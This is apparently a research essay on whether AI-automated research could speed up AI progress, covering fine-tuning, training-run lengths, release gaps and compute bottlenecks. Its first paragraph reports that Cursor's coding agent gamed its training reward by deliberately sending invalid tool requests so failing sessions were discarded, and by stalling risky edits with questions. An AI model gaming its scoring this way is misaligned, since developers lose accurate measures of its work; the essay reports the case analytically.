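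These gains are useful but small, and fine-tuning can spread bad lessons as well as good ones to every copy of a model within hours. A human researcher's bad habit doesn't reach the entire staff that quickly. At first, Cursor discarded sessions in which the agent sent an invalid request to a tool. The agent learned to send one whenever it was likely to fail the task, because a discarded session couldn't earn a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues corrected the scoring both times.

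Fine-tuning can also make a model forget. The model uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that improves one can damage others. Rank and colleagues point out that ten hours of training on function calling alone produces a less general model, though their scores don't measure the loss. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in examples of older skills or by penalising large changes, but they also have to retest many skills they never meant to change.

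Combining what separate copies have learned is also difficult, because the effects of weights do not simply add up. For example, a tiny model might multiply two weights, both equal to 1, when the right answer is 3. One copy learns to raise the first weight to 3, and another learns to raise the second to 3. Each copy now gives the right answer, but applying both changes gives 3 × 3 = 9, and averaging the copies' weights gives 2 × 2 = 4. Real models have billions of interacting weights. Averaging sometimes works when the copies have changed only a little, but it is not reliable.

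Developers often use distillation instead. They fine-tune a shared model into several specialists, for example in maths and coding, and then train one student model with all of them as teachers. Lambert traces this method to the MiMo-V2-Flash model and reports that DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models also use it. The method requires another training run. For thousands of instances doing ordinary work, it is simpler to collect their records and train one model on them, as Cursor does.

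With continual learning, a model would keep learning as it worked, without forgetting and without a separate training run. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might still generalise poorly and continual learning might remain unsolved, but thought this unlikely.

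In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues published a method that lets a model with 27 billion weights change its own weights. They tested it by giving the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models made better repairs. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the paper could mark a major turning point. But repairing a fault is a narrower task than learning from months of varied work while keeping every older skill. For now, lessons reach all instances in batches, a few hours apart at best.

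### Whether training creates abilities or draws them out

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at using abilities it already has. One reason is that training can strengthen a successful attempt only if the model makes one. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

Researchers test this by giving the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Suppose the original solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the trained model in 50%. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but both will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. If the advantage disappears like this on most problems, training has made the model more reliable without extending what it can do. Cursor notes that a growing number of papers argue for this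 view, and that some also find less variety in the trained model's answers.

Cursor's own results for Composer 2 were different. During reinforcement learning, both the model's average result and its best result from several attempts improved. Cursor concludes that training increased the range of problems the model could solve. That is plausible, because a model that has learned to solve easier problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then make those successes more frequent. But Cursor was testing its own model, partly on its own benchmark, and a limited number of attempts can't distinguish a new ability from one that the original model would have shown once in a million tries.

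The objection applies less to distillation and to fine-tuning on examples, where the answers can come from outside the model. It also matters less for the immediate speed of research than it may seem, because a laboratory benefits from a more reliable model whether or not the ability counts as new. If a model's success rate rises from once in 10,000 attempts to half the time, it needs 5,000 times fewer attempts for each success.

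The dispute matters more for how long post-training can keep improving the same pretrained model. In another experiment, Cursor made three versions of a smaller model, each with a different amount of extra pretraining on code, then gave them identical reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards, so the quality of the starting model still limits what a given amount of reinforcement learning achieves. OpenAI's 18 months with GPT-4o suggest that post-training can keep improving a model for a long time before it reaches its limit. Even so, after two rounds of improving Kimi K2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute.

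## Retraining: how long a new model generation takes

Cursor could have kept fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, but chose to train a larger model from scratch. Training from scratch takes months, while a round of fine-tuning may take days, but the new model can use everything the company has learned since it last trained one from scratch. How quickly research turns into better models therefore depends partly on how often developers need to train from scratch and how much they can shorten the process.

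### What a new version may contain

To retrain from scratch, a company sets all the weights to random numbers and repeats every stage, beginning with pretraining. In continued training, it loads an earlier model's weights and pretrains them further, usually on different data. The quickest option is to keep the pretrained model, known as the base model, and change only the post-training. Companies can release the result of any of these methods under a new version number, and they often don't say which one they used.

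Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge. The training needed to apply a research advance depends on which stage the advance improves.

| Advance | Usual way to get it into a model |
|---|---|
| New architecture (the arrangement of the model's calculations) | Retraining from scratch |
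| New way of splitting text into tokens | Retraining from scratch |
| Better selection of pretraining text | Retraining for the full benefit, continued training for part of it |
| Recent or specialised data, longer contexts | Continued training |
| New reward, RL environments or worked examples | Post-training only |

Weights learned for one architecture are usually of little use in another. A new reward only changes which attempts count as successes, so the old weights are a good starting point. Changes to the training data fall in between. A few extra weeks of training can teach a model about recent events, but if researchers find a better way to filter all the pretraining text, the existing model has already learned from trillions of tokens selected by the worse method.

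These are rules of thumb, and developers can sometimes carry old weights into a new design. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in April 2019. Epoch AI lists its training time as 296 days. During that time, OpenAI enlarged the model, gave it new information about the game and adapted it to game updates. Instead of restarting each time, the team altered the trained model, a procedure it called "surgery". When it added units to the network, for example, it set the weights leading out of them to zero, so the enlarged model played exactly as before until training changed those weights.

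Afterwards, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from random weights, using the final design and no surgery. Rerun took about two months and a fifth of the compute, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. But OpenAI estimated that restarting after each of its roughly 20 major changes would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. Keeping the old weights saved a lot of time while the design was still changing, but it produced a weaker player than training from scratch on the final design. Rerun also relied on the first ten months of work, which the team had spent finding that design.

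### How long frontier runs take

Epoch AI's records include these large language models:

| Model | Published | Training time, days | Training compute, operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

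In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training times had grown 40% a year since 2020. For the very largest models, though, most of that growth came before GPT-4. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took almost the same time to train. Companies that acquired more chips used them to train bigger models and didn't finish any sooner.

About three months is therefore the best available figure for a frontier run, but it is becoming dated. The latest language model in the records is LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, a much smaller model that took 133 days. The figures also mostly cover pretraining. Some leading companies now spend more compute on post-training, so the two together may well take longer than 90 days.

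The evidence for newer models is indirect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, so OpenAI took at most five months to finish training and testing after collecting its last data. A three-month training run would fit this timing, but pretraining may have begun long before April.

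### What sets the length of a run

The basic arithmetic is

run length = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved).

xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of over 100,000 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them average 45% of that speed, 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations take 90 days. By the same formula, a million chips would need only nine days. They would really take a good deal longer, because training proceeds in steps that can't run at the same time.

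At each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the weights, and change them once. The next step starts from the new weights. A company can occupy more chips by making the batches bigger, which gives a more reliable estimate of how the weights should change. Once the estimate is good enough, more text per step adds little. OpenAI researchers published an approximate rule for this in 2018:

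steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

The critical batch size depends on the task and the stage of training. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps. Doubling the batch size from there cuts the number of steps by only a quarter, and the model has to process 50% more text to reach the same performance. Adding more chips cannot reduce the number of steps below the minimum.

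The chips also have to exchange results at every step. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of communication. If ten times as many chips share the same batch, the arithmetic takes only 1 second, but the communication still takes 1 second. The step then takes 2 seconds instead of 11, so the run is 5.5 times as fast, not ten times. Engineers can hide some of the communication by doing it during the arithmetic. They can also connect separate sites. Developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

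Larger clusters break down more often, too. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. After each interruption, the run has to resume from the last saved copy of the weights. Meta's chips still spent over 90% of the time training, so frequent failures need not lengthen a run much if saving and restarting are quick.

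Getting the chips also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of them takes about half a year, and that a data centre for hundreds of thousands typically takes one to two years to build. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus cluster exceptionally fast, in 122 days. A company that wants to halve a 90-day training run by doubling its chips will usually wait much longer for them than the 45 days it saves.

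Better software can shorten a training run without new chips. Forethought points out that if a company doubles the efficiency of its training, it can train an equally good model in half the time, provided that the work divides well enough among the chips. It can instead keep the run the same length and get a better model. Runs have stayed at 90 to 100 days since GPT-4, which suggests that companies have mostly chosen better models over shorter runs.

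### Why a developer might train for longer

A run twice as long gets twice the compute from the same chips, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The disadvantage is that a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. Imagine a company with a fixed release date that must decide when to start. If methods and hardware together improve by a factor of g each year, a run of T years starts with technology that is g^T times less efficient than what will exist at the end. The useful training it gets is proportional to

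T ÷ g^T,

which is greatest when T = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI puts software progress at 3× a year and improvement in chips for the same price at 1.35×, so g is 4.05 and the best T is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Extending the 1.4-fold trend, it expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Its other analysis assumes a limit of one year and arrives at about 2029. Both dates depend on a trend that the largest models in the table had stopped following by 2023.

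If software progress became ten times as fast, so that efficiency tripled every five weeks, the best run length under the formula would fall to about 32 days. A three-month run would finish with badly outdated methods, so companies would have good reason to accept smaller runs.

It is doubtful that the formula describes real decisions well. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compares it with past training runs. Their lengths are consistent with most versions of the upper limit, but the paper finds no support for the idea that developers choose lengths this way. Epoch AI itself notes that a company can add new chips partway through a run. OpenAI's surgery on its Dota 2 system shows that a company can sometimes add new methods too, which makes a long run less of a commitment.

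### Gaps between releases

In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Counting version numbers today gives a gap of a few weeks. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) measured the average time between flagship releases up to mid-July 2026. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (SwiftAlerts, 2026) used a stricter count in June, leaving out minor versions.

| | Segreto, 2024 | Segreto, 2025 | Segreto, 2026 to mid-July | SwiftAlerts, year to mid-2026 |
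|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, days | 116 | 55 | 29 | 61 |
| OpenAI, days | 103 | 52 | 35 | 73 |

The last column converts rates of six and five major releases a year into days between releases. Segreto attributes part of the fall to companies releasing improvements in small instalments instead of saving them up for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. Leaving out the small instalments roughly doubles the gaps. This stricter count still includes o1 and o3, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o by post-training alone, according to SemiAnalysis, so it isn't a count of full retraining.

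The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes GPT-5.5 as the first model since GPT-4.5 for which OpenAI fully retrained the base model, and lists five versions released in between, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the date of Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). If The Next Web is right, OpenAI went almost 14 months between new base models while releasing something every month or two.

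GPT-6 Astra came out only 133 days after GPT-5.5. Its knowledge runs up to the month GPT-5.5 came out, so OpenAI must have trained it on newer data, whether from scratch or from earlier weights. One four-month gap isn't a trend, but OpenAI's measurements of its base models also suggest that pretraining matters more again. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a perfect one scores 0.

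In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's 2026 releases evidently contain more than new post-training. However, the measurements use text from OpenAI's own code and can't distinguish better methods from bigger runs. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the two explanations.

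Post-training remains important. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how fast reasoning models with freely available weights would have improved if their base models had stayed equally good at predicting text. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would still have risen 52% as fast as those of the best such models actually did (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

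This evidence suggests that the shorter gaps between releases in 2025 came mainly from post-training and from releasing smaller improvements. In 2026, new pretraining has played a larger part, at least at OpenAI. None of this evidence shows that a full training run has become shorter.

Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company's research improves its models by 12 points a year. Customers wait up to 12 months for an improvement if the company releases once a year, and up to one month if it releases monthly. When the company switches to monthly releases, a backlog of improvements reaches the public early, so its published scores jump even though its research is no faster.

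### How much faster research shortens the cycle

Suppose a company takes 80 days to find improvements, 90 to train a model with them and 30 to evaluate it, and finishes each stage before starting the next. The cycle takes 200 days. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, it takes

8 + 90 + 30 = 128 days,

which is a 1.6-fold gain. Even instant research would leave 120 days and a gain of 1.7. A company that also halved the training time would get the cycle down to 83 days, a gain of 2.4. The research speed-up helps more when the new version needs only post-training. If that takes 10 days instead of 90, the cycle falls from 120 days to 48, or 2.5-fold, and evaluation becomes the longest stage.

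Delays unrelated to research also lengthen a short cycle by a larger percentage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). A six-week delay would add 21% to the 200-day cycle and 33% to the 128-day one.

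Companies usually overlap their work on successive models, though. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd recounts that Claude Mythos came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and cost about five times as much to use. Todd infers from the price that Mythos is about five times as large, which would mean it has a different base model. If pretraining it took around three months, Anthropic began before it had released Opus 4.6.

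When the stages overlap, the time between models depends on the longest stage rather than the total. In the example, the company can do research for the next model while the current one trains, and start a new run every 90 days. Making research ten times as fast cuts the time from first idea to release from 200 days to 128, but new models still come out every 90 days because the training cluster is already in constant use.

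Researchers working ten times as fast can do work that used to take 900 days in the 90 days between the starts of two training runs, so each model can improve more on the last. The 1.6-fold figure doesn't include this improvement, because it measures only how often models appear. How much better each model gets depends on whether the company has enough chips to test all the extra ideas while a training run is using the cluster.

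The result is different again if research is the longest stage, as it may have been when new frontier models came a year or more apart. If research takes 360 days, and training and evaluation take as long as before, overlapping the stages produces a new model every 360 days. Research that is ten times as fast takes 36 days, so training becomes the longest stage and a new model comes every 90 days. That is a fourfold gain, compared with 3.1-fold if the company runs the stages one after another. Speeding up research further would not shorten the 90 days between models.

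Starting several training runs at once doesn't get around this limit. If the company splits its cluster between two runs, each takes about 180 days. It can still release a model every 90 days by staggering the runs, but each model uses methods that are three months older. To release models more often, it needs more chips, more efficient training or smaller models.

Overlapping the stages also delays feedback. With a run starting every 90 days, the company begins training the second model on the day it starts evaluating the first. If the evaluation reveals a fault in the pretraining data that post-training can't repair, the company can't correct it until the third model. The company could instead leave the cluster idle until it has the results and has worked out what to change. Faster research would shorten that pause from 110 days to 38.

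## Compute: whether more researchers can make up for a fixed number of chips

Researchers who work ten times as fast may have ten times as many ideas to test, and each test needs chips. If a company can't get more chips, the extra researchers have to learn more from the chips it already has. The main dispute about premise 4 of the argument from copying is whether they can.

### Why experiments need chips

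No theory reliably predicts how a change to the training method will affect a large model, so researchers train models with and without the change and compare them. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text (the 6ND rule). A test model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 74 hours on one H100 chip running at 45% of its top speed. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, takes 100 times as long on the same chip.

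In a year, a cluster of 100,000 of these chips could run four experiments the size of Grok 3's training run, or about 4,000 experiments a thousandth of that size. The number of ideas a company can test therefore depends heavily on how small an experiment can be and still give the right answer.

AI researchers need chips to run, and so do their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes these two uses of compute and notes that a shortage of either could hold back progress. A company with a fixed number of chips has to take some from experiments to run more AI researchers.

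### How developers divide their compute

Press reports and stock-market filings roughly show how much compute goes to research and development (R&D), including final training runs, and how much goes to serving users.

| | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | Final training runs, share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | not known |
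| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending from press reports of figures the company had shown investors, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also compiled spending figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic's figures come from the press too, but MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to publish theirs when they went public.

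The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which estimates the cost of training each released model and compares it with the company's R&D compute spending over roughly the same period. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain.

The remaining 77% to 90% of R&D compute went partly to experiments and partly to generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Dollars are also an imperfect measure of compute use, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run. Even so, experiments probably use several times as much compute as final runs.

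The split between research and serving users is similar in more recent figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Research compute can also grow while final training runs shrink. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, because its spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

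### A formula for the trade-off

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weight on each input, it is

F = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

F is the resulting research effort, L is research labour and K is experiment compute. Each is measured relative to today, so it starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so extra labour alone achieves nothing. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. Above 1, labour can replace compute well enough that adding labour raises research effort without limit, even if compute's share of it becomes tiny.

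Suppose labour rises a thousandfold, compute stays fixed and σ is 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.43. Then L^ρ is 0.052, K^ρ is 1, and their average is 0.526. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.33, gives F = 4.5. L^ρ can't fall below zero however much labour the company adds, so F can't exceed 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
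| 3.5-fold | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

These figures leave out the parallelisation penalty. If the extra labour comes from more copies and λ is 0.6, the thousandfold increase speeds progress 2.5-fold at σ = 0.7, 8-fold at σ = 1 and 29-fold at σ = 2. Davidson and Houlden assumed σ = 1 in their example of 30 copies working 30 times as fast, which is why its exponent was 0.5.

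σ barely matters in the first row of the table, which is close to present experience. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that overall R&D would double in speed once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. All four columns come close to that, so even a precise measurement of today's speed-up would be little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase.

The value of σ also determines how a company should divide its chips between AI researchers and experiments. Suppose AI does all the research and an even split is best. If each AI researcher then needs only a tenth as much computing power, the even split remains best at σ = 1. At σ = 0.7, the best split gives experiments 67% of the chips, because ideas have become plentiful and experiments are scarce. At σ = 2, it gives the researchers 91%.

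Changes in how companies use their chips could therefore be evidence about σ. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures outsiders could use to follow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. One week can't show a trend, and the 12% may include experiments that AI agents ran as well as the agents' own thinking.

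### An estimate from four developers

Another way to estimate σ is to look at past spending. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought far more compute per researcher as a result. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the amount per researcher should hardly have changed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that people did all the research in this period and that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted. The production function then implies

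ln(K ÷ L) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant,

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. On a graph of the first logarithm against the second, σ is the slope. If σ is 2.58, halving the price of compute leads a company to use six times as much of it per researcher. If σ is 0.7, the company uses only 1.6 times as much.

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the error by simulation. Even with the larger error, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9, which is entirely above 1. On this evidence, a company with abundant AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

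They then tried a second version of the model. As a company's best models grow, it may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so a fixed amount of compute provides fewer useful experiments. The second version therefore replaces K with the number of experiments the company can run at close to full size:

E = x × experiment compute ÷ training compute.

Here x measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size test, x is 1,000. Better training methods don't increase E, because they make the experiments and the full-size model more efficient by the same factor.

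This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when estimated by simulation. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-full-size experiments.

The same data produced opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-full-size experiment rose. Over the decade, compute became a larger share of research costs and wages a smaller one. In the first version, this meant companies were shifting their spending toward something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when they can easily switch to it. In the second, the price rose faster than wages and companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

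Neither version is clearly right. If the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed enormously. The second relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

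That assumption holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant for the whole decade, although this is one of the two inputs whose effect the second version is meant to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so only changes in staff numbers determine σ, and those numbers include employees who do no research.

Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of R&D as on final runs in 2024, a very different ratio from one to three. Whatever the ratio, the estimates are unaffected if it stayed the same over the decade, but both could be wrong if it rose or fell.

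Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both results, which rest on data from only four companies and on the assumption that all researchers are equally good. Their study shows that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be, but it doesn't establish that size. More recent theory hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI could take over research from people, acknowledges that limited compute for experiments might stop the process but leaves this to later work.

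### The analogy with manufacturing

Sceptics have turned to estimates of σ from other industries because, as Epoch AI acknowledged, nobody had a good one for AI research. Epoch AI cited a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. If AI research works the same way, progress can never become more than about five times as fast on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI expected any acceleration driven by software alone to fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

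Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out this argument and responds to it. Other economic estimates that Davidson has heard of correspond to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87, or a maximum speed-up of 2-fold to 100-fold. The sceptic also argues that a laboratory will slow down once it has made its experiments as efficient as possible, because each new advance takes more experiments as researchers use up the easy ideas.

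One reply is that nobody has tested the formula anywhere near this range. In the data behind economic estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two. Doubling labour raises output 1.38-fold at σ = 0.7, 1.41-fold at σ = 1 and 1.46-fold at σ = 2. Economists have to infer σ from these small differences, and forecasters then extend the curve to a thousandfold increase in labour, where the same three values give 4.5-fold, 32-fold and 266-fold increases in output. This is a strong objection to treating 5 as a hard ceiling, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher.

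Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and σ = 1 fits long-run economic growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because a factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't use them well at first, but over the years its owners find production methods that suit the larger workforce. Forethought argues that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. But some of that reorganisation would need compute, because a company has to run some large experiments to find out which small ones predict their results.

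Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not better or faster ones. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That exceeds the formula's ceiling of 5 for unlimited labour at σ = 0.7, if better researchers count simply as more labour. Eight guesses about an imaginary company are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI researchers expect better judgement to speed up progress a lot, even with the same chips.

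Davidson also talked to AI researchers about what a company could do with almost unlimited research labour. It could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early, come up with better ideas and optimise every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of testing an idea at a thousandth of full size. Partly because of these conversations, Davidson thinks it is implausible that the maximum speed-up is below 10-fold and fairly implausible that it is below 30-fold. Sceptics can disagree, since nobody has measured the total savings.

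### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If better methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can test twice as many such models on the same chips. Both inputs to the formula, researchers and experiments, then grow together even though the number of chips is fixed.

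In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, however, the company's best AI model improves too, so the number of experiments the company can run near that level stays the same. Forethought responds that if progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed over the past decade, but it did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run fell sharply.

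That is good evidence against a σ near zero, but it doesn't settle what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total experiment compute and the number of researchers both rose throughout the decade.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining improvements used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute developing each one took. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, a little over fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 3, so developing an improvement took a shrinking amount of compute relative to training the largest models.

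Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. But if the compute needed for the most demanding advances kept doubling every year, a company with a fixed number of chips could make only half as many of them each year as the year before. To keep up, its researchers would have to use compute twice as efficiently every year.

Developers with few chips provide some evidence that more researchers can make up for limited compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a company that is behind can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. The leading company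 has nobody to copy, so it is harder for it to avoid running experiments.

Forethought adds that a company needs only one productive line of research that doesn't depend heavily on compute. If large pretraining experiments become the bottleneck, AI researchers might work on better tools for existing models or better training data instead. The production function doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that all research needs the two inputs in the same way. The argument is sound, but switching helps only if the alternatives can produce a lot of progress on their own.

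Davidson's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. Forethought describes the difference between the two ends of that range as small until labour has grown by more than a factor of 1,000. The difference appears to matter sooner in the table, where a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips.

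### What changes when companies buy more chips

The fixed stock of chips is an assumption for studying an acceleration so rapid that it would end before anyone could build new data centres. So far, the leading companies have been buying chips rapidly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You.

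In the production function, the maximum speed-up rises in proportion to compute. If σ is 0.7 and experiment compute grows fourfold in a year, the maximum rises from 5 to 20. More AI labour also gives a company a reason to buy more chips, because each additional experiment is more valuable when there are good ideas to test.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is 3.5 times as fast. With four times the compute as well, it is 6.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's use of the formula to attribute much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to compute is disputed, but the calculation shows why we can't credit researchers alone when progress accelerates.

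### Methods that work best in large runs

A separate objection is that some methods help mainly in large training runs. The transformer, for example, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient in training runs thirty times larger. A company with all the researchers and experiments it could use might therefore still gain little from such a method until it had enough chips for a larger run.

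Those two figures imply that the transformer's advantage grew in proportion to compute^0.42. If that relationship also held for much larger models, quadrupling training compute every year would increase its advantage 1.8-fold annually. Anyone who used the older design as a baseline would count that increase as software progress, even if researchers had no new ideas that year.

This could make a large difference to forecasts. Suppose software appears to become three times as efficient each year, but a factor of 1.8 comes from larger training runs. New ideas then account for a factor of only about 1.7. If AI researchers fitted ten years of new ideas into one year on the same chips, efficiency would rise about 200-fold. Crediting the entire threefold gain to research would lead to a forecast of a 59,000-fold rise.

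Nobody knows how much past progress was of this kind. Epoch AI suspects that a few such methods account for much of the measured gain. It also warns that the usual estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, some of which could change a result by nearly a factor of ten. The transformer experiments used far smaller models than today's, and the transformer's advantage may stop growing at some size. The evidence is strong enough to make it unsafe to extrapolate directly from past software progress, but too weak to show how much lower the projection should be.

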